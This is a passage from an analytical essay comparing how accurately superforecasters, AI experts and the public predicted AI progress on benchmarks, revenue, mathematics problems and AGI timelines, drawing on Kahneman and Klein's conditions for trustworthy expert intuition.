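The superforecasters gave a lower probability every time, which is what the third premise predicts. To judge how much this should count, we can use the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results were according to one group than according to the other. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply:

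2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI should then favour the experts by 65 to 1.

But the outcomes were not independent. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and a better model tends to score higher on all of them. GPT-4 set the 2023 record on MMLU, and a version of it with further training set the MATH record. The systems that reached gold level at the Olympiad were also language models. If all four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, the evidence counts as only a single question, or a ratio of about 2 to 4.

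A reader's starting point also matters. The last column of the next table is for a reader who initially trusted the superforecasters three times as much because of their record in geopolitics. For each separate surprise, it uses the average ratio across the four questions, which is about 2.8.

| Number of separate surprises | Likelihood ratio | Odds after starting at 3 to 1 for the superforecasters |
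|---|---|---|
| Four | 65 | 22 to 1 for the experts |
| Two | 8 | 2.7 to 1 for the experts |
| One | 2.8 | about even |

The lower rows of the table are probably closer to the truth than the upper rows. The three benchmarks hardly count as three separate surprises. The Olympiad deserves some separate weight because it came later than the other tests and required long proofs.

The figure of 65 may be too high even if the outcomes were independent. The first three probabilities are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, since a benchmark score can take many values. A strict comparison would use the probability of the score itself, which would reduce the 65 to about 21 if both groups' forecasts were bell-shaped and equally wide. The experts' 21.4% for MATH is also surprisingly high, because Steinhardt puts their 95th percentile at a score of 95%, almost exactly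 the final score. The institute may have averaged individual forecasts, or settled the question on a lower score than Metaculus did. The tournament also had so few AI specialists that one or two people could have shifted any of these numbers.

The superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, as critics charge, and the experts greatly underestimated it too. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts implied about a 1 in 500 chance that all of them would happen, compared with 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time would have given 1 in 16, about 31 times the experts' figure.

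### Questions on which forecasters expected too much

Forecasters have not underestimated every kind of AI progress. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that when forecasts in that contest were too high, they tended to be far too high, with the true value more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. MATH and MMLU are famous partly because the results were so surprising, so they may exaggerate how badly forecasters did on AI as a whole.

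Across the 38 XPT questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own subject were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. Knowing a subject therefore gave experts no general advantage over superforecasters. But this is weak evidence about AI in particular, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which almost any careful person would have answered well.

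On the climate questions, both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary of the report.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

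The superforecasters' forecast for carbon capture was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The superforecasters evidently don't assume that every technology will develop slowly, so a general tendency to expect little change cannot explain their low forecasts for AI. It is therefore more plausible that they lacked some specific knowledge about AI, which is the explanation the critics prefer.

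The same table also supports the other side. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both climate comparisons and all four AI ones, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Hadshar found that the experts' forecasts of AI spending were also higher, and closer to the outcome. Experts might produce this pattern because they understand their field, or because they are optimistic about it and sometimes get lucky. Only forecasts about a technology that disappoints can distinguish these explanations. In this set, those were the climate forecasts, where the experts did worse. But the climate experts were different people from the AI specialists, so this doesn't prove that the AI specialists were merely optimistic.

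### Simple rules and distant risks

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

This weakens the second premise, that superforecasters underestimated AI progress because they knew too little about machine learning. The experts knew more, and their forecasts were still less accurate than simply extending the past trend. At least on questions with a long record of past values, both groups would have done better to rely more on the trend and less on their own judgment.

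MATH had no such record. In the summer of 2021 it had only a few scores, all low, and a rule based on them would have completely failed to predict Minerva's score. A forecaster could still have looked at how fast AI had improved on earlier benchmarks. One reader of Steinhardt's results mentioned LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Making this comparison means taking an outside view, which requires no training in machine learning, but someone has to know about LAMBADA to make it.

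The fourth premise, that superforecasters' AGI dates deserve a discount, depends on a link between short-run accuracy and long-run judgment. The XPT is the only test of such a link so far, and it concerns risk rather than AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. If the specialists, whom Karger and colleagues found to be the more pessimistic group, were right to worry about AI, one might have expected the most accurate participants to be more worried too.

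That result neither supports nor refutes the critics. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and someone can forecast hydrogen prices well without any insight into AGI. The institute also didn't compare forecasters' accuracy with the dates they predicted for AGI, and a person can expect AGI soon without expecting a catastrophe. When the next group of XPT questions comes due in 2030, the institute plans to check whether the people who forecast best over five to eight years hold different views about the more distant future.

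## How forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 are turning out

The XPT had very few AI specialists, and its forecasting closed before ChatGPT came out. LEAP is a better test on both counts. It began in June 2025, and its panelists answer five or six questions about AI roughly once a month.

### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 339 experts in the first three survey waves for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy researchers. They also recruited 60 superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc. and about 1,400 members of the public.

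More than half of the computer scientists are professors, mostly at leading universities. But only 20 of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel is weak evidence of what insiders believe.

"Expert" is also broader here than in the criticism of superforecasters. Economists and policy researchers make up 55% of the experts. Murphy and colleagues weight the four expert groups equally, so half of any overall expert result comes from people who may never have trained a neural network.

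The experts who took part differed somewhat from those invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. The researchers corrected for this by giving some answers more weight, which hardly changed the results. The correction works only if the lab employees who joined think like those who declined.

The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert, even though LEAP pays experts twice as much. Superforecasters also wrote longer explanations, with 47% running to more than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. Superforecasters may have made up for some gaps in their knowledge with more research.

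### Small differences between the groups

Murphy and colleagues compared superforecasters with experts on 68 forecasts where a higher number clearly meant either more or less AI progress. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on 69% of them. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time.

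The 68 forecasts came from only 14 questions, because many questions asked for low, middle and high estimates for each of several years. Superforecasters expected less progress in about 18 forecasts, six of which came from one question about driverless taxis. They expected more progress in three, all about drugs in 2040. The groups therefore disagreed about fewer subjects than the percentages suggest. The table gives the medians for the taxi and drug questions.

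| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2027 | 7% | 2% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% |

The taxi question looks at first like a case of superforecasters failing to appreciate exponential growth. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided an estimated 0.27% of trips. Reaching 8% by the end of 2030 would take a 30-fold increase over six years, or about 76% a year:

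(8 ÷ 0.27)^(1/6) ≈ 1.76

The superforecasters clearly didn't assume linear growth. The experts' forecast of 20% implies that the share will roughly double every year. One panelist noted that Waymo, the largest operator, was more than doubling its business annually, while others doubted that success in Phoenix or Miami would carry over to cities with snow. Knowing how neural networks learn helps a little with that question, but so does knowing about city regulations and taxi fares.

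### Computer scientists and economists gave similar answers

If knowing more about machine learning leads people to expect faster progress, computer scientists and industry staff should have given higher forecasts than economists and policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues compared the four expert groups in pairs on all 68 forecasts, for 408 comparisons in total. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

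Economists presumably know less about the technical drivers of AI progress than computer scientists do, yet they expected much the same future. This counts against the second premise of the charge, that superforecasters give those drivers too little weight because they lack technical knowledge. Industry staff, who have the most to gain from AI, were not noticeably more optimistic than anyone else, which counts against the opposite charge that self-interest makes AI experts too optimistic.

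With between 68 and 119 people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed small differences. The economists and policy researchers also knew a good deal about AI. Many of the economists were invited because they write about AI and technology, and the policy group included staff of Epoch AI, which measures growth in compute. The comparison suggests that being able to build AI makes little difference to the forecasts of people who already follow it closely. It doesn't show that people can forecast AI well without following it.

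The public's answers suggest that following AI does affect people's forecasts. The median member of the public expected AI to solve 50% of the problems on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2030, while the median expert expected 75%. But the public also spent less time on the surveys and differed from the experts in many other ways. General forecasting skill does not seem to explain the gap, because members of the public who had forecast accurately in earlier studies did not consistently expect more or less AI progress than those who had forecast badly.

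### A forecast that the institute first misreported

The LEAP survey described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields, does years of research in weeks or months, and writes novels good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, a widely quoted result that needs careful reading.

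The survey asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose it. The institute first reported these answers as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report in November 2025 after readers pointed out the mistake.

Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, could answer 23%. Someone who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panelist will agree on it, and otherwise expects none to, could give the same answer. We can't tell from the answer how likely either person thinks rapid progress is.

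We can still compare the groups, because everyone answered the same question. Superforecasters expected 14% of panelists to choose "rapid", experts 23% and the public 26%. The rapid scenario also requires robots that do many household tasks faster than most people, so doubts about robots may have affected the comparison as much as doubts about computers. One panelist expected rapid progress in most areas but not in robotics.

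### AGI forecasts in spring 2026

LEAP asked directly about AGI in the same spring 2026 survey that covered METR's time horizons. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did.

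The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, they are earlier than the dates by which the groups think AGI is more likely than not. If the experts' medians belonged to one person, that person's chance of AGI by 2050 would be

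0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

and would not pass 50% until about 2057. The same calculation gives superforecasters a 40% chance by 2047.

In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050, less than half the experts' 45.5%. Superforecasters in LEAP gave roughly twice the XPT superforecasters' figure, and the gap between superforecasters and experts closed. Different people answered a different question in LEAP, so part of the change may come from the wording. But the complaint that superforecasters expect AGI much later than experts does not fit LEAP's results.

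It may still hold for some kinds of expert. The 2050 median covers the whole expert panel, and computer scientists or industry staff may expect AGI earlier than economists. The close agreement among the four groups in the first three waves makes a very large difference less likely, but those waves did not include a question about when AGI will arrive.

The superforecasters had also changed their minds more than the experts about AI's importance. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Panelists answered on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

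| Average expected impact by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which halved the gap between them. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, eight weeks of argument had barely changed the sceptics' forecasts, so perhaps superforecasters respond more to events than to arguments. But the superforecasters also started lower and had more to correct, and the collaboration was about catastrophe rather than impact.

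### Scores on mathematics and coding

Murphy and colleagues plan to use LEAP's results to identify the best forecasters and find out what they believe about the more distant future. The broadest comparison so far is Todd's article of October 2026, which concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. But Todd chose which results to discuss, and several of the forecasts he scored were his own.

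The table combines results from Todd, Murphy and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covers LEAP's fourth wave.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | close to experts | 27% | about 41% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55% | close to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
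| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% | – | – | at least 33% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 4% | close to experts | – | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All the forecasts were too low. But experts and superforecasters gave such similar answers on FrontierMath and the use of AI at work that the results are only weak evidence about which group understands AI better.

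FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that can take an expert hours or days to solve. The questions covered its three easier tiers, on which the best AI had scored 19% when the panel made its forecasts. The error for 2025 was modest, since the median expert thought there was a 25% chance of a score above 41.3% and the actual score was just below that. The forecasts for 2027 were much further off. AI reached 94% more than a year before the deadline, which was higher than the experts' median forecast for 2030 and slightly higher than the score they gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded by then.

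Extending the trend would have made forecasts more accurate, but still too low. The score rose by 1.07 on the log-odds scale between April and December 2025. At that pace, it would have reached only about two-thirds by September 2026. The actual score was higher, so progress sped up. Even at the earlier pace, the score would have reached about 93% by the end of 2027, far above the 55% that experts expected.

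Some panelists had reasoned similarly. One pointed out that scores on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and expected FrontierMath to reach 70–80% or more by 2028. This reasoning required knowledge of earlier benchmarks but not of how the systems worked. A mathematician on the panel, by contrast, was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math", arguing that advanced mathematics needs creativity that does not come from patterns in language.

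Forecasters with experience in AI did better in another survey. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Nearly three-quarters of the forecasters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. One accurate forecast can't show whether familiarity with AI helped them, as critics of superforecasters could argue, or whether they were just optimistic about progress. Half of them also expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and people who expect fast progress everywhere will do well on questions where progress is fast, however much they know about AI.

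The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, look even worse than those for FrontierMath. In November and December 2025, LEAP's experts forecast a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd reports a top score of 53% by the end of 2025. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average in all three groups.

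However, the benchmark was very small. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noted that GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems, while the best earlier models had solved one each. Every extra problem adds almost seven percentage points. A system that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in six. The website also changes its problems from time to time, and LEAP counts the best score on any set, which gives developers several chances of a lucky result. The forecasts were too low, but the jump from 7% to 33% is weaker evidence of a leap in ability than it sounds, because it amounts to only four more problems.

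### Revenue and use at work

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The companies were already earning $100 billion a year in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. As with the XPT's forecasts of training costs, the mistake was largely about business, specifically how many people would pay for AI and how much.

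Todd may also have overestimated revenue. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, although a lower figure would still fall within the stated range.

The work-use forecast was low because the starting figure given to the panel seems to have been too low. LEAP told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in September 2024. The economists behind that estimate later revised their study, and Murphy and colleagues now take the figure for November 2024 to be 4.1%. The median expert had expected the share to double, from 2% to 4%, by the end of 2025. If the newer figures are comparable, it grew from 4.1% to 5.7%, or by about 39%, so the panel overestimated how quickly use would grow.

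It would therefore be misleading to count this as another case of forecasters underestimating AI progress. Most also thought AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and Todd thinks they were right. Their worst errors were about what AI systems can do, especially in mathematics.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. From 18 August to 15 September that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public to estimate the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems (*Wave 2*, 2025).

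The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters, the public and all four groups of experts gave broadly similar answers. Todd gave 7% for 2027.

In September 2026, about a year after the survey closed, OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Todd notes that by October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics.

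A forecast of 10% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 1.62, where 2 is the worst possible. The most confident tenth of the experts gave at least 44.5%, which scores about 0.62 or better. But because the groups' medians were so similar, the result is no reason to prefer experts to superforecasters, or either group to the public.

The prize rules may partly explain the low forecast for 2027. They require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award, and many panelists who gave low forecasts argued that this made the early dates almost impossible, however good AI became. But the delay can't explain the forecast for 2040, because that date leaves plenty of time for the wait. A 60% chance over 15 years is only about 6% a year if spread evenly.

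The explanations show how people with relevant knowledge went wrong. One mathematician wrote that AI could apply known techniques but did not seem able to do this kind of creative work at all. Others pointed out that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known methods, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They understood well how hard the problems were but misjudged how fast AI would improve. Panelists who gave high forecasts often relied on a public remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Anyone who read the news could have known about the remark, but they still had to decide whether to believe a company with a commercial interest in the claim.

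One expert thought that some of the problems were especially suitable for AI, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The expert cited the four-colour theorem as a comparison. It says that four colours are enough to fill in any map so that no neighbouring regions match, and mathematicians proved it in the 1970s by reducing it to a very large number of cases and having a computer check them. The expert drew on the history of mathematics rather than on the machine-learning knowledge that critics say superforecasters lack or the record of short-term accuracy that their defenders point to.

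### AI and virologists

In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and biologists when AI would match virologists on a test of their practical knowledge. Both groups expected it to happen later than it did. The biologists knew far more about the work AI would have to match, but they could not tell from that how quickly AI was learning to do it. Superforecasters with no background in biology or AI made the same kind of mistake. Like the Millennium question, the study counts against both groups' forecasts but does not show that specialists in the subject do better.

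## When an AI researcher's intuition can be trusted

AI researchers who forecast AGI may be in a similar position to the biologists who misjudged when AI would match virologists, because training neural networks is a different task from predicting what the whole field will achieve in 20 years.

### Regularity, practice and feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of expert intuition. Klein had studied commanders of fire crews, who often make good decisions under great time pressure. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how well each would do, even after results from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the two expected to disagree about when to trust professionals' intuition,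 but mostly agreed.

In their account, intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation reminds an expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. This works only if the environment contains cues that reliably indicate what happens next and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Fire commanders can develop reliable intuition because burning buildings usually give signs before they collapse, and experienced commanders have seen many fires. Some nurses in newborn intensive care units could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests did. At first they couldn't say how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases found the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders get plenty of practice, but a share's price already reflects what the public knows about the company, so they have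 few useful patterns left to learn. Chance alone does not rule out skill, since poker players can learn to recognise good bets even though they lose some of them.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician whose hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid were often right. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease.

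A person's confidence is a poor guide to their skill. It depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, so several pieces of weak evidence that repeat one another can make someone very sure. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise develops only under particular conditions.

Even a real expert may be skilled at only part of the job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may judge unpaid bills well but miss signs of fraud, and weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. A financial analyst may know which companies will do well without knowing which shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein think this is the rule among professionals. This partial skill can make them overconfident, because they get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and little on long-term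 ones.

### Predicting the loss of a training run

One of the most predictable quantities in machine learning is the loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a scaling law to the results and extend the curve to a larger one. Suppose a run of 10²⁰ FLOP ends at a loss of 2.7, of which 1.7 would remain however much compute the developer used. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest by 10%, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP should end at

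1.7 + 1.0 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 2.36

Researchers get fast feedback because small training runs can finish within hours and they can watch a large run's loss throughout training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

A formula produced this success, so we can learn little from it about anyone's intuition. Kahneman and Klein note that algorithms do especially well in very regular environments, where people's occasional lapses of attention put them at a disadvantage.

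Researchers can still go wrong here if they have not tried the right alternatives. In 2020 OpenAI published a scaling law that implied developers should use most of their extra compute for bigger models, and DeepMind corrected it two years later with Chinchilla. Developers had plenty of feedback on the models they trained, but they could not learn from it how a different balance between model size and training data would have worked.

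Researchers also can't infer what a model will be able to do from its predicted loss alone. On one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Predicting which research idea will work

Choosing which idea to test is closer to what people usually mean by research intuition. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave specialists descriptions of two ideas from a published paper, such as two ways to get round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 25 specialists worked on language models and had written an average of 19 papers each. Five were assigned to each of five topics, and about two-thirds had published on their assigned topic.

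A majority vote of the five specialists picked the better idea in 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the rate expected from chance. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two-thirds. Wen and colleagues also combined the answers of the best specialist on each topic, which were 60% correct, but they chose those specialists by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best scorer would get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence of skill.

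Elaborate mathematics sometimes misled the specialists. When Wen and colleagues selected pairs of ideas in which the more mathematical one had done worse, people often chose it anyway.

A language model did better after training on the results of past research. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it consult older papers. It chose correctly in 64.4% of the specialists' 45 pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Every test pair included an idea published after the model's original training data ended, so the answers could not have been in that data. The model also got 63.6% right on a small set of unpublished projects.

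So there are regularities to learn, and researchers mainly lack practice. A researcher who finished one substantial experiment a month would need 500 years to see 6,000 results. Kahneman and Klein explain the success of simple formulas in medicine and clinical psychology in much the same way. When cues are weak, a statistical method is more likely than a person to find them, and it uses them consistently. They cite a review of 136 comparisons in which formulas clearly beat professionals in 63, lost in eight and did about as well in the rest.

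General knowledge of AI was not enough for the language models either. Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 got only about 52% right. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so guessing at random each time would have scored about 25%. Training on past results made a large difference. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that small models with such training matched or beat leading general-purpose ones.

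The comparison may be unfair to researchers, because the specialists spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and judged other people's ideas from summaries. A researcher planning an experiment knows the code and can run a small trial first. Published papers are also an unrepresentative sample of ideas, because researchers rarely publish a new method that performs worse than an old one.

Language models have beaten specialists at prediction in neuroscience too, according to *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Both the specialists and the models were right more often when they were more confident. This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein, who say only that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Someone with a little skill may know which of their answers are guesses, but a confident person may still have no skill.

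### Predicting next year's benchmark scores

Benchmark scores often rise along an S-shaped curve, a pattern forecasters can learn. But the pace can change, as it did when AI progress sped up in 2024. Feedback takes months or a year to arrive, and by then AI may have nearly solved the benchmark. A single new model can also raise scores on many tests at once, so forecasters learn far less from ten forecasts than they would if the results were independent.

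Specialists' results have been mixed, as one would expect from slow feedback. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were close, while the AI experts in the XPT predicted scores that were much too low. Todd, who writes about AI but does not train models, made similar mistakes and learned from them. After joining LEAP in August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, and AI passed it before the end of 2025. By then Todd had corrected the mistakes behind the earlier low forecasts, and reports making more accurate ones since. This is one person's judgment of a few forecasts, but it shows that quick feedback can correct a specific error.

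Following a written rule can make people more accurate even if they learn nothing new. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a formula for each of 29 clinicians, imitating how that clinician made diagnoses from personality tests. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they treated the same evidence the same way every time. An AI researcher who usually expects last year's gain in log-odds to repeat might also do better by always applying that rule than by adjusting it by feel.

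### Predicting AGI

The only useful feedback anyone has had on when AGI will arrive is that the earliest predictions have failed. Growth in compute may be one of the regularities that lead to AGI, but nobody knows how much compute is enough. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, researchers' intuitions about the date deserve little trust. The same is true of superforecasters' intuitions, because superforecasters have practiced on questions that mostly resolved within a year and had nothing to do with AGI.

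The largest body of evidence on researchers' views is a series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research project, began in 2016. It asked people who publish at leading AI conferences one of two questions about human-level AI. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table shows the years by which the researchers, taken together, thought each had a 50% chance of happening.

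| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two questions should have similar answers, because an occupation consists of tasks and both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not businesses use them. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the answers in 2023 were 69 years apart.

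Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each set and combined the curves to produce these dates, so no individual necessarily gave any of them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that fitting and combining the curves both involve choices. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts had put the 2022 answer for tasks at 2059 instead of 2060. But such choices cannot explain the 69-year gap between the two questions' dates.

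What the questions brought to mind may better explain the gap between the two answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, the researchers considered several jobs, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar effect with car prices. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 think of expensive cars, and then estimate a much higher average than people who are first asked about $30,000. Kahneman and Klein argue that such errors occur only when people have no skilled response. If they are right, the gap suggests that most of the researchers had no trained intuition about the date of full automation.

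The dates have also been unstable. The forecast for all tasks hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but over the next fourteen months it shifted 13 years earlier, and the forecast for all occupations shifted 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period, so researchers had good reason to change their minds, but people who already had a good sense of how fast the field was moving would have had less to correct. An influx of enthusiasts probably doesn't explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared had responded to the survey at similar rates.

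The surveys also asked about nearer milestones. The 2016 answers held up fairly well overall, but researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well and as quickly as shop workers within about six years, which didn't happen. They also thought it would be more than 40 years before AI could routinely prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. In 2023 they gave at least an even chance that AI could build a website that processes payments, or fine-tune a language model, by 2028. That forecast was probably a little slow, since by late 2026 AI systems were completing software tasks that would take a person about a working week.

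The forecasts were much further off on famous open problems in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, roughly 30 years after the survey. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

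LEAP's experts answered a similar question nine months after the AI Impacts survey, and their forecasts for a solution were much earlier, though still too late. They also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance by 2040, while another quarter gave no more than 30%. If they had all learned to read the same reliable cues, their answers should have been closer.

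A correct prediction would not prove much either. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw, in July 2025, the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt may have understood something others missed, but many public figures make predictions about AI, and some will be right by luck. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance tend to become overconfident.

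### Good models from people with untrained intuition

Researchers can reply that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and that a forecast can also come from calculation. An engineer can calculate whether an unusual bridge will stand without having seen many like it, because engineers have tested the underlying theory on other structures. AI researchers may likewise understand what drives progress even if their intuition about timing is worthless.

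Some evidence supports this. Steinhardt listed ways to improve AI's MATH score, and most of them happened. Cotra's model gave dates for advanced AI that now look too late, but its assumptions were explicit, so Crox could find the main error and correct it, which would have been impossible with a hunch.

However, researchers have tested some parts of these models far better than others. They have checked the link between compute and loss over many orders of magnitude. The link between loss and useful abilities is looser, and they have hardly begun to test how those abilities add up to the work of an entire occupation. Where data is lacking, the modeller has to choose a number by untrained intuition, as Cotra did when she lowered her estimate of algorithmic progress.

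A forecaster can use a researcher's model of AI progress without accepting the researcher's predicted date. Critics are right that a superforecaster who ignores scaling laws throws away useful information. But one who accounts for them may reasonably choose different numbers for the parts of the model that nobody has tested.

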